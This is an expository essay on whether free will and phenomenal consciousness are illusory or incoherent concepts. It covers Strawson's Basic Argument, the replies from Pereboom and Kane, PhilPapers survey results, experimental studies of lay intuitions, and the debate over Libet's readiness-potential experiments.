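# Is consciousness like free will? Arguments that a contested concept is illusory or incoherent

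## What it means to call a concept illusory or incoherent

Free will is the control over one's actions that would make one responsible for them. Phenomenal consciousness is the fact that there is something it is like to have an experience. Most people assume they have both. Some philosophers hold that nobody has free will, a smaller number hold that phenomenal consciousness does not exist, and a few think both assumptions are wrong for the same reason. Critics reply that this kind of reasoning, if it worked, would also show that there is no external world, meaning nothing that exists whether or not anyone perceives or thinks of it.

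Much of the difficulty is in working out what the deniers are claiming. "Free will does not exist", "free will makes no sense" and "scientists should stop talking about free will" are separate claims, and good evidence for one can fail to support another.

### Free will

A woman finds a wallet on a bus seat, thinks about it for a minute, and keeps the cash. Most people would blame her. They assume that she could have handed the wallet to the driver, and that the decision came from her, since nobody threatened her and she was not sleepwalking. They also assume that she deserves the blame, which is a stronger claim than that a scolding would improve her behaviour. Philosophers use "free will" to mean some mix of the power to do otherwise, being the source of one's acts, and deserving blame or credit. They disagree about what responsibility requires.

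The classic threat to free will is determinism, the view that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. If determinism is true, the state of the world a century before the woman's birth already settled that she would keep the money. Compatibilists think free will can exist even if determinism is true. They might argue that she could have done otherwise in the sense that matters, because she would have returned the wallet if she had wanted to, or that she acted freely because she can recognise reasons and act on them. Libertarians, in the non-political sense, think that free will requires determinism to be false and that people do have free will. Others share the libertarians' demanding idea of free will but think nobody has it. A compatibilist and a denier can agree about every event in the woman's brain and still disagree about whether she acted freely, so at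 least part of their disagreement is about what the term "free will" commits us to.

### Phenomenal consciousness and the hard problem

When someone eats a raspberry, receptors on the tongue respond, the brain classifies the taste, and the person reaches for another. The raspberry also tastes a certain way to the person eating it, and this is the phenomenal part of the experience. *Eliminativism about consciousness* (Irvine and Sprevak, 2018) adds the feel of silk and the sound of birds singing as examples, and uses the common term "qualia" for such felt qualities. It distinguishes these from access consciousness, the philosopher Ned Block's name for the abilities that go with being conscious, such as holding information in memory, reporting it and planning with it. Nobody in this debate denies that people are awake, see things and complain of toothache.

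The hard problem is the question of why brain processes are accompanied by phenomenal consciousness at all. Suppose neuroscientists could explain every step in the brain from the first receptor's response to a raspberry to the word "delicious". They would have explained what the brain does, but one could still ask why going through those steps feels like anything, or why it feels like this. Most philosophers and theorists take consciousness to be purely physical, but Mørch (2023) points out in *Non-physicalist Theories of Consciousness* that a significant minority do not, partly because it may seem impossible to capture in physical terms what seeing red is like. Someone who denies phenomenal consciousness avoids the hard problem but then has to explain why people think consciousness is hard to explain, which is known as the meta-problem.

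### Four verdicts on a concept

The concept of a witch is empty, meaning that something could have met its conditions but nothing does. The world might have contained people who soured milk by magic, so it took evidence and not just logic to conclude that it contains none. Once we accept that there are no witches, there is no point in looking for better ways to detect them. The useful questions are about the believers, such as why neighbours accused each other and how interrogators got confessions. The concepts of Zeus and of phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off, are also empty.

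The concept of a round square fails in a different way. Its conditions contradict each other, so nothing could meet them, and philosophers call such a concept incoherent. No empirical evidence bears on whether round squares exist. Some contradictions are harder to see, and finding the one in "largest prime" takes a proof. If there were a largest prime, we could multiply together all the primes up to it and add 1. Dividing the result by any of those primes leaves a remainder of 1, so it must have a prime factor larger than all of them. Anyone who calls free will incoherent has to mean that it contains a similarly hidden contradiction, since people use the phrase every day without noticing one. The right response to such a claim is to check each step of the derivation, and then to ask which of the conditions people could give up without losing what they cared about.

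The concept of a heap is vague, but it is neither illusory nor incoherent. One grain of sand is not a heap and a million piled-up grains are, but no particular grain turns a non-heap into a heap. It is a mistake to keep looking for the exact number, because someone could know all the facts about the sand and the question "is this a heap?" might still have no answer. One can still pick a cut-off that suits some purpose. Vagueness by itself does not show that there are no heaps, and showing only that "conscious" has blurred edges is likewise no argument against the clear cases.

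In the most favorable case, the concept is sound and only the description attached to it is wrong. People once classed whales as fish. When zoologists worked out that whales are mammals, nobody concluded that there are no whales. Zoologists corrected the description and went on studying the same animals.

When a common belief about something proves false, it is often hard to decide whether the thing doesn't exist, as with witches, or exists but was misunderstood, as with whales, which were once thought to be fish. Villagers called particular women witches, but we now say that there were no witches, not that witches were ordinary women without magic powers. Magic was apparently more central to the idea of a witch than being a fish was to the idea of a whale.

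### Denying a thing and dropping a word

Eliminativism is the view that a supposed thing does not exist, or that serious inquiry should drop the word for it. These are different claims, so Irvine and Sprevak advise first asking an eliminativist, "Do you want to eliminate entities or talk about entities?"

Whether something exists is a separate question from whether the concept of it is useful. The physicist Ernst Mach held that atoms do not exist, yet wanted physicists to keep talking about them because doing so helped with prediction. The psychologist B. F. Skinner took the opposite position on the inner life. "The objection to inner states is not that they do not exist", Skinner wrote in 1953, but that they do not help explain behaviour.

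They also need different arguments. To argue that something doesn't exist, one must first specify what is in question in a way that believers accept, then show that nothing in the world matches it. Believers, agnostics and deniers have to agree on what the thing would be like if it existed, or they are arguing about words. Usually they can rely on a description, but where the description is itself disputed, as with consciousness, one can instead point to examples, such as the feel of silk or the taste of a raspberry, and to whatever else is of that kind.

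Scientists rarely abandon a term without good reason, so anyone who wants to eliminate one has to show that it does damage and that something better is available. Irvine made such a case against "consciousness" in 2012. Some experimenters briefly flash an image, force the viewer to choose between answers such as "square" and "circle", and calculate from the choices how sensitive the viewer is to the image. This measure is stable and free of bias, but it often implies that people saw things they insist they did not see. Other experimenters rely on what people report about their own experience. These results are closer to what viewers would acknowledge, but they shift with the way the reports are collected. The two kinds of measure regularly conflict, and Irvine sees no principled way to choose between them. Irvine proposes naming each phenomenon after the procedure that measures it. I find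 this persuasive as advice for laboratories, but it doesn't settle whether people have experiences such as the taste of raspberries, and Irvine doesn't claim that it does.

People can keep using a word after they stop believing in the thing it names. Irvine and Sprevak expect that psychologists who reject phenomenal feelings would go on mentioning them, much as a psychologist who studies children's dreams would mention Santa Claus. A judge who thinks free will is a myth can still ask whether someone signed a contract of her own free will, meaning that nobody forced her.

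Illusionism is the view that phenomenal consciousness seems to exist but does not, and that this persistent false appearance needs explaining. Its best-known current defender is the philosopher Keith Frankish. Strong illusionism holds that there are no phenomenal properties. Weak illusionism holds that experiences do have phenomenal properties, but that these lack some of the features they seem to have, such as being private or impossible to put into words. In terms of the four verdicts, the strong version treats phenomenal consciousness more like a witch and the weak version more like a whale.

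In the free will literature, "illusionism" usually means something different from illusionism about consciousness. The philosopher Saul Smilansky holds that people have illusory beliefs about free will and that it is right to leave those beliefs in place because they benefit people and society. This is a recommendation about how to handle a false belief, whereas someone could accept illusionism about consciousness and think everyone should be told about it.

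### Some standard moves

To debunk a belief is to argue that it is unjustified because its causes have nothing to do with whether it is true. If I am sure that a horse will win, but only because a hypnotist planted the idea, I should stop being sure. The horse may still win, so it takes a further argument to show that the belief is false.

A Moorean argument, named after the philosopher G. E. Moore, rejects a theory because it denies something more certain than any of its premises. Critics of eliminativism about consciousness often argue in this spirit. John Searle wrote in 1997, "Surely no sane person could deny the existence of feelings". Irvine and Sprevak quote several similar remarks and observe that not even Descartes doubted the existence of his own conscious experience.

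An argument proves too much when its form would also establish something plainly false or unacceptable. Suppose a councillor opposes a new swimming pool because somebody could drown in it. The same reasoning would justify closing the beach and banning bathtubs, so something is wrong with it, even if nobody has yet said what. The councillor can either find a relevant difference between pools and bathtubs or accept the ban on bathtubs. Philosophers accused of proving too much have the same options, and some accept the unwelcome conclusion.

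### What philosophers believe

PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work, surveyed philosophers in October and November 2020. It invited 7,685, mostly faculty in English-speaking countries, and 1,785 completed the survey. The percentages in *Survey Results* combine respondents who accept an answer with those who only lean towards it. Respondents could endorse more than one answer, and "other" includes those combinations, so some rows add up to more than 100%.

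| Question and options, as PhilPapers worded them | Accept or lean towards | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Free will: compatibilism, libertarianism, or no free will? | compatibilism 59.2%; libertarianism 18.8%; no free will 11.2%; other 13.5% | 1,758 |
| Consciousness: dualism, eliminativism, functionalism, identity theory, or panpsychism? | functionalism 33.0%; dualism 22.0%; identity theory 13.3%; panpsychism 7.5%; eliminativism 4.5%; other 29.1% | 1,020 |
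| Hard problem of consciousness (is there one?): yes or no? | yes 62.4%; no 29.8%; other 8.0% | 998 |
| External world: idealism, skepticism, or non-skeptical realism? | non-skeptical realism 79.5%; idealism 6.6%; skepticism 5.4%; other 11.6% | 1,764 |

Dualists think that consciousness is something in addition to the physical. Functionalists think that it consists in what brain states do, identity theorists think that it is certain brain states, and panpsychists think that even the basic constituents of matter have some form of it. Idealists think that reality is fundamentally mental, skeptics think that we cannot know about a world outside our minds, and non-skeptical realists think that there is such a world and that we do know about it.

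Denying free will is a minority view, but it is about two and a half times as popular as eliminativism about consciousness. The survey answer "no free will" covers both those who think free will merely doesn't exist, like witches, and those who think it is incoherent, like a round square. We therefore can't tell how many hold each view. In the survey, 2.5% called the free will question too unclear to answer and 1.0% thought there was no fact of the matter. Support for "no free will" has fallen a little. In departments comparable to those in the first PhilPapers survey, it went from 12.2% in 2009 to 10.0% in 2020, and among philosophers who answered both times, it went from 14.8% to 9.5%.

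In the PhilPapers survey, 46 respondents accepted or leaned towards eliminativism about consciousness, but only two respondents rejected adult humans when asked which groups have some conscious members. The two questions did not go to exactly the same people, so the comparison is rough. Still, the most likely explanation is that most eliminativists use the word "conscious" in some everyday or access sense while denying phenomenal consciousness. Doubt about the hard problem is also different from eliminativism. Even if all 46 were among the 297 who answered that there is no hard problem, they would make up less than a sixth of that group. The rest presumably think that consciousness is real and that explaining it is an ordinary, if difficult, job.

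Consciousness and the hard problem were among 60 extra questions. PhilPapers assigned each philosopher ten of these, and they could volunteer to answer more. Volunteering might have skewed the sample towards enthusiasts, but it hardly affected the eliminativist share, which was 4.2% among philosophers assigned the consciousness question and 4.0% overall, counting skipped answers in both cases.

PhilPapers lists the 2020 round of its survey as the most recent. In a separate study published in 2021, David Yaden and Derek Anderson put PhilPapers questions to professional philosophers and looked at the traits that go with each view. *What Predicts Professional Philosophers' Views?*, a report on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, lists a link between right-leaning politics and belief in libertarian free will, and another between being an analytic philosopher and realism about the external world.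 *Lay Perspectives on the Physical and Nonphysical Nature of Consciousness* (2025) asked laypeople the same questions about consciousness and about digestion. Participants generally treated digestion as physical but gave mixed answers about consciousness.

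## Galen Strawson's argument that free will is impossible

The British philosopher Galen Strawson thinks free will is impossible whether or not determinism is true. *The Impossibility of Moral Responsibility* (Strawson, 1994) sets out what he calls the Basic Argument, which is meant to prove that nobody can be "truly" or "ultimately" responsible for anything they do.

Strawson explains ultimate responsibility with the story of heaven and hell. If people had this responsibility, it would at least make sense to suppose that eternal torment could be a just punishment for some of them and eternal bliss a just reward for others. One can understand the idea without believing the story, and Strawson notes that many atheists have believed in this kind of responsibility. He gives a less lurid version in a later essay, *The Bounds of Freedom*, where he says that people are ultimately responsible only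 if punishing them can be fair even when it has no practical point.

### The Basic Argument

Strawson has published several versions of the argument. Put together, they go like this:

1. When you act for a reason, you do what you do because of the way you are, mentally speaking. Your desires, values and beliefs lead you to it.
2. So to be ultimately responsible for what you do, you must be ultimately responsible for the way you are, at least in some mental respects.
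3. To be ultimately responsible for the way you are, you must have consciously chosen to be that way and succeeded in bringing it about.
4. You could only make such a choice if you already had preferences and values to choose by.
5. To be ultimately responsible for that choice, you must be responsible for those earlier preferences too. So you must have chosen them, using preferences that were earlier still, and so on without end.
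6. Nobody can complete an endless series of choices. So nobody is ultimately responsible for the way they are, or for what they do.

Strawson illustrates his argument with an ordinary decision. On the evening of a national holiday, you are outside a shop with ten pounds left, and the shop's last cake costs ten pounds. On the steps, someone is collecting for the charity Oxfam. Suppose you give them the money because, at that moment, you care more about hungry strangers than about dessert. Perhaps you care because you noticed five years ago that you were stingy, disliked it, and made yourself give a little every month until it came easily. It's doubtful that you can take credit for this change, because you minded being stingy, and had the persistence to do something about it, as a result of the way you already were. Plenty of stingy people never notice, or don't mind. Perhaps a generous aunt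 made an impression on you as a child, but you didn't choose her or the temperament that made you listen to her. However many times you have improved yourself, the first time you did so with a character that came from your genes and upbringing.

Strawson accepts that people can change themselves, but he argues that they can't do it in a way that makes them ultimately responsible for the result. Reincarnation wouldn't help, because the same problem would arise for the earlier life.

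None of the six steps mentions determinism. If determinism is false and a random event in your brain tipped you towards the tin, you had no say in that event either, so it can't earn you the credit. Strawson's argument therefore avoids a criticism that *Reframing the Free Will Debate* (2025) makes of the field, that philosophers still focus mostly on whether free will is compatible with determinism, although most would reject determinism if asked.

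### Incoherent or merely absent

Strawson says the notion of ultimate responsibility is incoherent in the way that a round square is. We can define a round square exactly, as a figure with four equal straight sides and four equal angles whose edge is everywhere the same distance from one point inside it. We know there are none because we understand the definition. Similarly, the story of heaven and hell clearly conveys what ultimate responsibility would be, and once we understand what it requires, we see that nobody could have it. A person would have to be the cause of himself, an idea that Nietzsche called "the best self-contradiction that has been conceived so far".

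To show that free will is incoherent, and not just missing from the world, Strawson needs each of his premises to be true of any possible agent. If human beings merely happened to act because of the way they are, some other creature might still have free will. Strawson answers that a being with no preferences or intentions couldn't be responsible for bringing anything about on purpose, so acting from a nature one already has is part of what it is to choose.

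The American philosopher Derk Pereboom also denies that people have the free will that would make them deserve blame, but for a different reason. In *Living without Free Will* (2001) he considers agent causation, the idea that a person can start a chain of events without anything else causing them to do so. He thinks this idea may well be coherent, and that people who had such a power could deserve praise and blame, but that physics gives us reason to doubt that anyone has it. Our bodies consist of particles, and our best theories say that particles follow laws that either determine what they do or fix the odds. If the laws are deterministic, they leave no room for the power. If they fix only the odds, people's free choices would have to match the odds physics gives for their bodies' movements over the long run, which would be a wild coincidence.

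Pereboom thinks free will of this kind is a coherent idea that nothing real fits, like a witch, rather than a contradiction, like a round square. New evidence could in principle change his mind, whereas no discovery about the brain could change Strawson's. They disagree about agents as well as physics. Strawson would ask why the agent used its special power to give the money away instead of buying the cake. He thinks the answer must lie in what the agent is like, and the regress starts again. Pereboom has to hold that being the uncaused source of the choice is enough for this kind of free will, even for someone who never chose their own character.

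### Does responsibility require making yourself?

Compatibilists, who were a majority of the philosophers PhilPapers surveyed, reject the second step. They hold that a woman who keeps a wallet she found is responsible, wherever her character came from, unless something like a threat, a hypnotist's command or kleptomania made her do it. *Only what exists can cause* (2022) reports a practical argument for keeping a concept like this, which is that without it we couldn't tell a person's own acts from acts someone forced on them, and courts rely on that distinction when they assign punishment.

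Strawson concedes that there is an important sense of "responsible" in which ordinary adults are fully responsible for what they do, and he says he has nothing to add to what compatibilists have written about it. He denies only that this is responsibility of the heaven-and-hell kind. A stubborn compatibilist can answer that punishing a normal adult who acted without coercion is just, without qualification. Strawson disagrees, and remarks, "We may have reached the end of argument."

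The regress may be less of a threat than it looks. The compatibilist Daniel Dennett compared it to a puzzle about mammals. If every mammal has a mammal for a mother, it seems there must have been either infinitely many mammals or none. In fact mammals evolved gradually from ancestors that weren't mammals, with no clear first mammal. Responsibility might develop in the same way. A baby is responsible for nothing and a normal adult for a good deal, with no first responsible choice in between. This seems right for the responsibility that parents gradually hand over to their children. It is less convincing for the kind that would make someone deserve heaven or hell, because that kind is supposed to rest ultimately with the agent. An adult who developed gradually from a blameless baby is still entirely the product of causes she didn't choose.

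Pereboom argues that compatibilists cannot consistently excuse a manipulated man and blame an ordinary person in a deterministic world. In his first case, neuroscientists control a man's brain from moment to moment so that he reasons selfishly and decides to commit a murder. The man meets the usual compatibilist conditions, since he acts on his own desires and nobody threatens him, but most of us would hesitate to blame him. In the second case, the neuroscientists only programmed him at the start of his life. In the third, a strict upbringing made him selfish, and in the fourth he is an ordinary person in a deterministic world. Pereboom sees no point in this series at which the man becomes responsible. A weakness of the argument is that other people manipulate the man in the first two cases. Nahmias, Morris and colleagues (2006), in *Is Incompatibilism Intuitive?*, suggest retelling the manipulation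 story without determinism. If people still excuse the man, then manipulation is what excuses him.

### Kane's self-forming choices

Robert Kane, a leading libertarian, accepts that people can be ultimately responsible only if they have, in some sense, made themselves, and he argues that they can do this. Sometimes a person is torn between what she thinks is right and what she wants. Kane proposes that in such struggles her effort of will is partly undetermined, so neither her character nor anything earlier settles the outcome. Whichever way she chooses, she acts on her own motives, and the choice helps to form the person she becomes. She can later be responsible for things she does without any struggle, because they come from a character she helped to make.

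Strawson replies that an undetermined effort leaves the outcome to luck. Suppose you are torn outside the shop, and after a struggle you give the money to Oxfam. If the outcome was undetermined, someone with exactly the same character and effort could have bought the cake. It's hard to see why you deserve more credit than that person.

In later work, Kane answers that chance doesn't cancel responsibility when someone was trying to do the thing that happened. If a man brings his fist down on a glass table in a rage, and it is a matter of chance whether the table breaks, he can't blame chance when it does. That seems correct, but the man was trying to do only one thing, whereas outside the shop you were trying to do two things that excluded each other, and nothing about you explains why one attempt succeeded. The example shows that you are responsible for giving in in about the same way as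 the man is responsible for breaking the table, which a compatibilist could also say.

Strawson writes that his notion of ultimate responsibility is effectively the same as Kane's, but he sets a stricter condition for it. Kane requires only that nothing beforehand was enough to settle the choice and that the motives on both sides were the agent's own. Strawson also requires the agent to be responsible for having those motives. In a child's first real struggle of conscience, all of the competing motives come from genes and upbringing, so no choice could ever meet Strawson's condition. If Kane's condition is enough, free will is coherent, and whether anyone has it depends on whether brains contain the right sort of indeterminacy at the right moments. Strawson thinks we would then never know whether anyone was responsible because, in his view, no evidence could show that determinism is false.

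### What people mean by free will

The Basic Argument is very hard to fault as an argument against heaven-and-hell responsibility. But if people don't ordinarily have that kind of responsibility in mind when they talk about free will, ruling it out does little to show that free will is impossible.

Strawson thinks ordinary people have this kind of responsibility in mind. He reports that the argument convinced almost all the students he discussed it with, and that only two rejected it in fifteen years. He also quotes people outside philosophy, such as John Patten, then Britain's education minister, who found it "self-evident" that everyone decides while growing up to be a good person or a bad one. But he admits that ordinary thought also supports the opposite view. People deciding whether to put money in the Oxfam tin, fully aware of their options, feel that this awareness is enough to make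 them responsible, whatever formed their character. In *Constitutive Moral Luck and Strawson's Argument for the Impossibility of Moral Responsibility*, Hartman argues that common sense both supports and contradicts the demand for self-creation, and counts this against the Basic Argument.

Students' reactions are not neutral evidence, either. Pereboom has also written that beginners tend to recoil from compatibilism, but Nahmias and colleagues suspect that this depends on the teacher. They say a compatibilist teacher can get most of a class to raise their hands for compatibilism.

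In *Surveying Freedom*, Nahmias, Morris and colleagues (2005) tested Florida State University students who had never taken a college philosophy course. In the first story, a supercomputer knows all the laws of nature and the complete state of the world in 2150. It deduces from these that a man named Jeremy, not yet born, will rob a bank in 2195, and he does. Other participants read that Jeremy saves a child or goes jogging instead. In a second story, the universe starts again and again from the same conditions, and each time a woman named Jill decides to steal a necklace. In a third, genes and environment completely cause everyone's beliefs and values. Identical twins grow up in different families, one selfish and one kind, and each later finds a wallet with $1,000. The twin from the selfish family keeps it, and his brother returns it.

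| What the person does | Acted of their own free will | Is morally responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Jeremy robs a bank | 76% | 83% |
| Jeremy saves a child | 68% | 88% |
| Jeremy goes jogging | 79% | not asked |
| Jill steals a necklace | 66% | 77% |
| Twin keeps the wallet | 76% | 60% |
| Twin returns the wallet | 76% | 64% |

In every case, most participants gave the compatibilist answer. The twins' story comes closest to Strawson's argument, because in it each man's values explicitly come from things he didn't choose. The twins also got the lowest scores for responsibility, as one would expect if the argument sways some people, although it didn't persuade the majority. Participants could have understood "responsible" in several ways, but in pilot studies Nahmias and colleagues asked whether the agents deserved reward or punishment and got similar results.

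Nichols and Knobe (2007), in *Moral Responsibility and Determinism*, got the opposite result by asking a more general question. They described two universes to undergraduates at the University of Utah. In Universe A, everything that happens is completely caused by whatever happened before it. Universe B is the same except that human decisions are not completely caused by the past. Over 90% of the students thought that our universe is more like B. When asked whether anyone in Universe A could be fully morally responsible, 86% said no. Other students read about Bill, a man in Universe A who burns down his house with his wife and three children inside so that he can be with his secretary, and 72% said that he was fully responsible. In a shorter version, in which Bill stabs his family, the figure was 50%.

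Nichols and Knobe suspected that anger was distorting people's judgment of Bill, so they compared a rapist with a man who cheats on his taxes. *Do we have (in)compatibilist intuitions?* (Inarimori, Honma and Miyazono, 2024), a review of this research, reports that in the deterministic universe, 64% held the rapist responsible but only 23% held the tax cheat responsible. In the other universe, the figures were 95% and 89%. This evidence suggests that people agree with Strawson on reflection that determinism is a threat, but strong feelings make them forget it.

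Later work has weakened that explanation. Florian Cova and colleagues gave similar stories to patients with a form of dementia that blunts emotional reactions, and the patients still blamed people like Bill. A meta-analysis of thirty studies found that emotion had a fairly small effect. But the gap between people's answers to general questions and their answers about particular cases has held up well.

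Some of the people who give incompatibilist answers may have misunderstood the story. Eddy Nahmias and Dylan Murray asked participants whether, in a deterministic universe, a person's decisions, wants and beliefs have any effect on what the person does. The correct answer is yes, because Jeremy in the supercomputer story still robs the bank because he wants the money, and determinism only adds that earlier events caused him to want it. Many participants said no, as if determinism bypassed the mind, and they were much less likely to think that anyone was free or responsible. David Rose and Shaun Nichols replied that people first decide that nobody in such a universe is free and then conclude that decisions have no effect. When Murray and Nahmias rewrote the stories to make clear that decisions still matter, fewer participants made the mistake and more participants said that people were responsible.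 This suggests that at least some of the incompatibilist answers came from misreading the story.

People who give compatibilist answers make mistakes too. In one experiment, Thomas Nadelhoffer and colleagues gave participants four statements that were false in Universe A, such as that there was a slight chance John could have skipped the French fries he ordered. Two thirds agreed with at least one, and the more they agreed, the more responsibility they assigned. Such people may hold others responsible in a deterministic universe only because they imagine that those others still have some freedom. This can't fully explain compatibilist answers, because the mistake was more common with general questions, where such answers are rarer.

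Most of these participants were American, but the pattern seems to hold in other countries. Inarimori and colleagues report a study that asked people in four countries the general question about Universe A. Most people in each country gave the incompatibilist answer (75% in the United States, 72% in India, 68% in Colombia and 63% in Hong Kong). In *For Whom Does Determinism Undermine Moral Responsibility?*, Hannikainen, Machery and colleagues (2019) gave concrete stories to 5,268 people in twenty countries. About half read about Bill, who kills his family in a deterministic universe, and nearly a third of these failed a comprehension check. Among the rest, only 47% said that Bill acted freely, but the average rating of his blameworthiness was still 4.7 on a scale from 1 to 7.

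The other half read about Martin, who decides to kill a friend, not knowing that scientists with a chip in his brain would have made him do it if he had decided against it. Like Bill, Martin couldn't have avoided the killing, but he made the decision himself, and 82% said that he acted freely. In the Americas, Europe and the Middle East, people blamed Martin more than Bill. In mainland China, Hong Kong, India and Indonesia, they blamed the two about equally. Participants who did better on three trick puzzles, which test whether people check their first answer, were less likely to call Bill free or to blame him, including in Asia.

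The comparison suggests that many people care whether an act really starts with the agent, which is part of what Strawson's argument needs. But the participants were not told where Martin got his jealousy or his values, so they could think he was the source of the killing without thinking he had created himself.

The researchers still disagree about what the answers mean. Knobe (2025), in *Do People Think That Free Will Is Incompatible with Determinism?*, argues that experimenters shouldn't treat people's strange answers as errors to eliminate. Participants say that in a deterministic universe people's actions wouldn't depend on their beliefs and values, but a computer's output would still depend on its data and code. They think someone there could give in to a craving for ice cream but couldn't resist one. Knobe concludes that people hold a very extreme form of incompatibilism but, much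 like philosophers, also have compatibilist intuitions. Sam Murray replied that a fair number of participants in one study agreed both that a person would do something no matter what and that there was a slight chance he could have chosen not to. Murray suspects that people who haven't taken a philosophy class have no concept of determinism.

If Murray is right, we can't learn much about whether the ordinary concept of free will is incoherent from people's answers about deterministic universes. Knobe's view is better for Strawson because it allows that people ordinarily have the demanding idea of free will, along with a less demanding one. But Pereboom, for example, thinks that determinism rules out responsibility without thinking that responsibility requires self-creation. A better test of Strawson's claim would leave out determinism and ask people whether someone who keeps a stranger's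 wallet must have chosen her own character to deserve any blame.

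## Libet's and Wegner's experiments on the feeling of deciding

Some people who deny free will argue from experiments, unlike Galen Strawson, whose argument that free will is impossible doesn't depend on any fact about the brain. They argue that one process produces the feeling of deciding and another makes us act, so the feeling is no evidence that we control what we do. The experiments they cite most often are those of the neurophysiologist Benjamin Libet and the psychologist Daniel Wegner.

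### Libet's clock

In 1965, Hans Kornhuber and Lüder Deecke reported that the readiness potential, an electrical signal measured on the scalp, builds up for a second or more before a voluntary movement. Few people feel that they decide to lift a finger a second before lifting it. Libet wanted to know when people feel they make the decision.

Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983), in *Time of Conscious Intention to Act*, studied six students and got usable data from five. Each student watched a spot of light circle a clock face every 2.56 seconds. After the spot had made one full circle, she flexed her fingers or wrist whenever she felt like it. Libet told the students to let the urge appear on its own, without planning when to move. Electrodes recorded the brain's activity and when the forearm muscle became active. After each movement, the student reported where the spot had been when she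 first became aware of wanting to move. A single readiness potential is too faint to measure well, so Libet averaged the recordings from 40 movements at a time.

| Event | Average time before the muscle became active |
|---|---|
| Readiness potential starts, in series where the student planned some of the movements | about 1,000 ms |
| Readiness potential starts, in series where every movement felt spontaneous | about 550 ms |
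| Student reports wanting to move | about 200 ms |
| Student reports actually moving | about 85 ms |

The brain activity started about 350 ms before the reported urge, even when every movement felt spontaneous. Libet concluded that the brain begins to initiate such acts unconsciously.

The last row of the table shows that the students reported moving before their muscles did anything. Libet also gave them faint pulses on the hand at random times, and on average they placed these about 50 ms too early. Correcting for that error puts the urge closer to the movement and widens the gap between the start of the brain activity and the urge. Later work gave more reason to distrust the reports. William Banks and Eve Isham played a beep 5 to 60 ms after people pressed a button, and the later the beep came, the later people said they had decided to press. They must have worked out the time of their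 decision partly from what happened afterwards.

Haggard and Libet later explained why the timing matters. If the conscious intention comes before the readiness potential, it could start the preparation for the movement. If it comes afterwards, it must be a consequence of brain activity and not its cause, so conscious free will cannot exist. That conclusion doesn't follow, because an effect of one event can also cause another. If a phone call from a hospital makes a man decide to drive there, his decision still gets him into the car. If Libet's timing is right, the conscious urge didn't start the process, but the hand might still not have moved without it.

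Libet himself did not deny free will. He thought people could veto a movement in the last 150 to 200 ms before it, and his participants did report suppressing urges. He also left open whether people consciously initiate the acts they deliberate about. Critics asked why a veto wouldn't have unconscious beginnings too. Libet later suggested that it might not need any, but it is hard to see why a veto would be an exception.

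### What the readiness potential measures

The philosopher Alfred Mele objects that Libet had no evidence that the brain had already decided to move when the readiness potential started. The early activity could be preparation, or the beginnings of an urge that the person may or may not act on. Mele points to an experiment in which people watched a Libet clock and pressed a button as soon as they heard a signal, which took them about 230 ms. If a new intention to move immediately takes roughly that long to produce a movement, then Libet's students probably decided about 200 ms before moving, which is when they said they did.

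Schurger, Sitta and Dehaene (2012), in *An accumulator model for spontaneous neural activity prior to self-initiated movement*, proposed another explanation for the early activity. Brain activity constantly drifts up and down, and its level at any moment is close to its level a moment earlier. They suggest that someone who agrees to move at some point lets activity in the motor system rise to just below the threshold for moving. Eventually a random drift crosses the threshold and the hand moves.

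Experimenters produce the readiness potential by lining up brain recordings at the moment of movement and averaging backwards, which leaves out any similar rise that no movement followed. Suppose a researcher studied waves washing over a harbour wall in the same way, keeping only the recordings from the seconds before each time it happened. The average would show the water climbing smoothly towards the top of the wall. This wouldn't show that the sea had started to flood the quay when the climb began, because the water often rose that far and fell back in the recordings the researcher discarded.

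Schurger and colleagues fitted their model to how long people waited before moving. With the same settings, it then reproduced the shape of the readiness potential almost exactly, up to the last 150 ms. They also ran a new version of Libet's experiment in which people had to press the button as soon as they heard an unpredictable click. If activity is always drifting, people should respond faster when a click comes while the activity is near the threshold. As predicted, the voltage had already drifted in the direction of a readiness potential before the clicks that got the fastest responses. People couldn't have been preparing for these clicks, because they couldn't predict them.

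On this account, the brain commits to moving only when activity crosses the threshold, about 150 ms before the movement. Participants reported their urge an average of 152 ms before it, so the gap Libet found disappears. Schurger and colleagues called his conclusion unfounded, but said they had shown only that the readiness potential could be random drift.

Libet had considered something like this in 1983 and replied that an unconscious trigger would still have to start the activity climbing. Schurger's model needs no such trigger. In the model, the person's conscious willingness to move at some point brings the activity within reach of the threshold. *The performance of mind* (2026) similarly argues that Libet's participants had already consciously decided to move, and only their awareness of the exact moment came late.

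Schurger's model also suggests that the readiness potential should disappear when people have reasons for their choice, because the reasons, rather than random drift, should then settle it. Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues (2019), in *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*, showed 18 people pairs of charities. In some trials, the participant chose which charity should get $1,000. In others, both charities got $500 whichever key the participant pressed. Participants took an average of 2.3 seconds over the choices that mattered and 1.0 second over the others. Their choices matched their earlier ratings of the charities 91% of the time when the choice mattered and 52% of the time when it didn't.

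The arbitrary choices came with a clear readiness potential. For the choices that mattered, the signal was not significantly different from zero, but this first analysis couldn't distinguish an absent signal from one it had failed to detect. When Maoz and colleagues measured the signal against a different baseline, they got moderate evidence that it was absent. Five of the 18 people still showed a significant downward trend in the trials that mattered, compared with 14 in the arbitrary ones. So the signal is at least much smaller in decisions that matter. This doesn't show that people make such decisions consciously, since other unconscious activity could lead up to them. But Libet's result comes from choices that people had no reason to make one way or the other, so it can't simply be extended to choosing a charity or keeping a wallet.

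### The evidence in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still disagree about what the readiness potential is. Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018), in *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, found that brain signals become less variable before people act on their own initiative, which suggests that some consistent preparation occurs alongside random drift. Other critics have pointed out that a steady build-up whose speed varies from trial to trial would explain the main findings equally well. That model doesn't help Libet much, because the start of its build-up doesn't mark a decision either.

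Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025), in *Probing for intentions*, asked students to press a key whenever they liked but to stop if they heard a tone, and then to say whether they had been preparing to move. Earlier studies had found a build-up of brain activity before the tone when people answered yes. This study found one only when people were so close to moving that they couldn't stop in time. Otherwise, those who said they had been preparing showed no more build-up than those who said they hadn't. Libet could accept this result, since he thought the early activity was unconscious. It is evidence against a different objection to him, that people are already aware of an intention when the readiness potential begins but the clock doesn't detect this.

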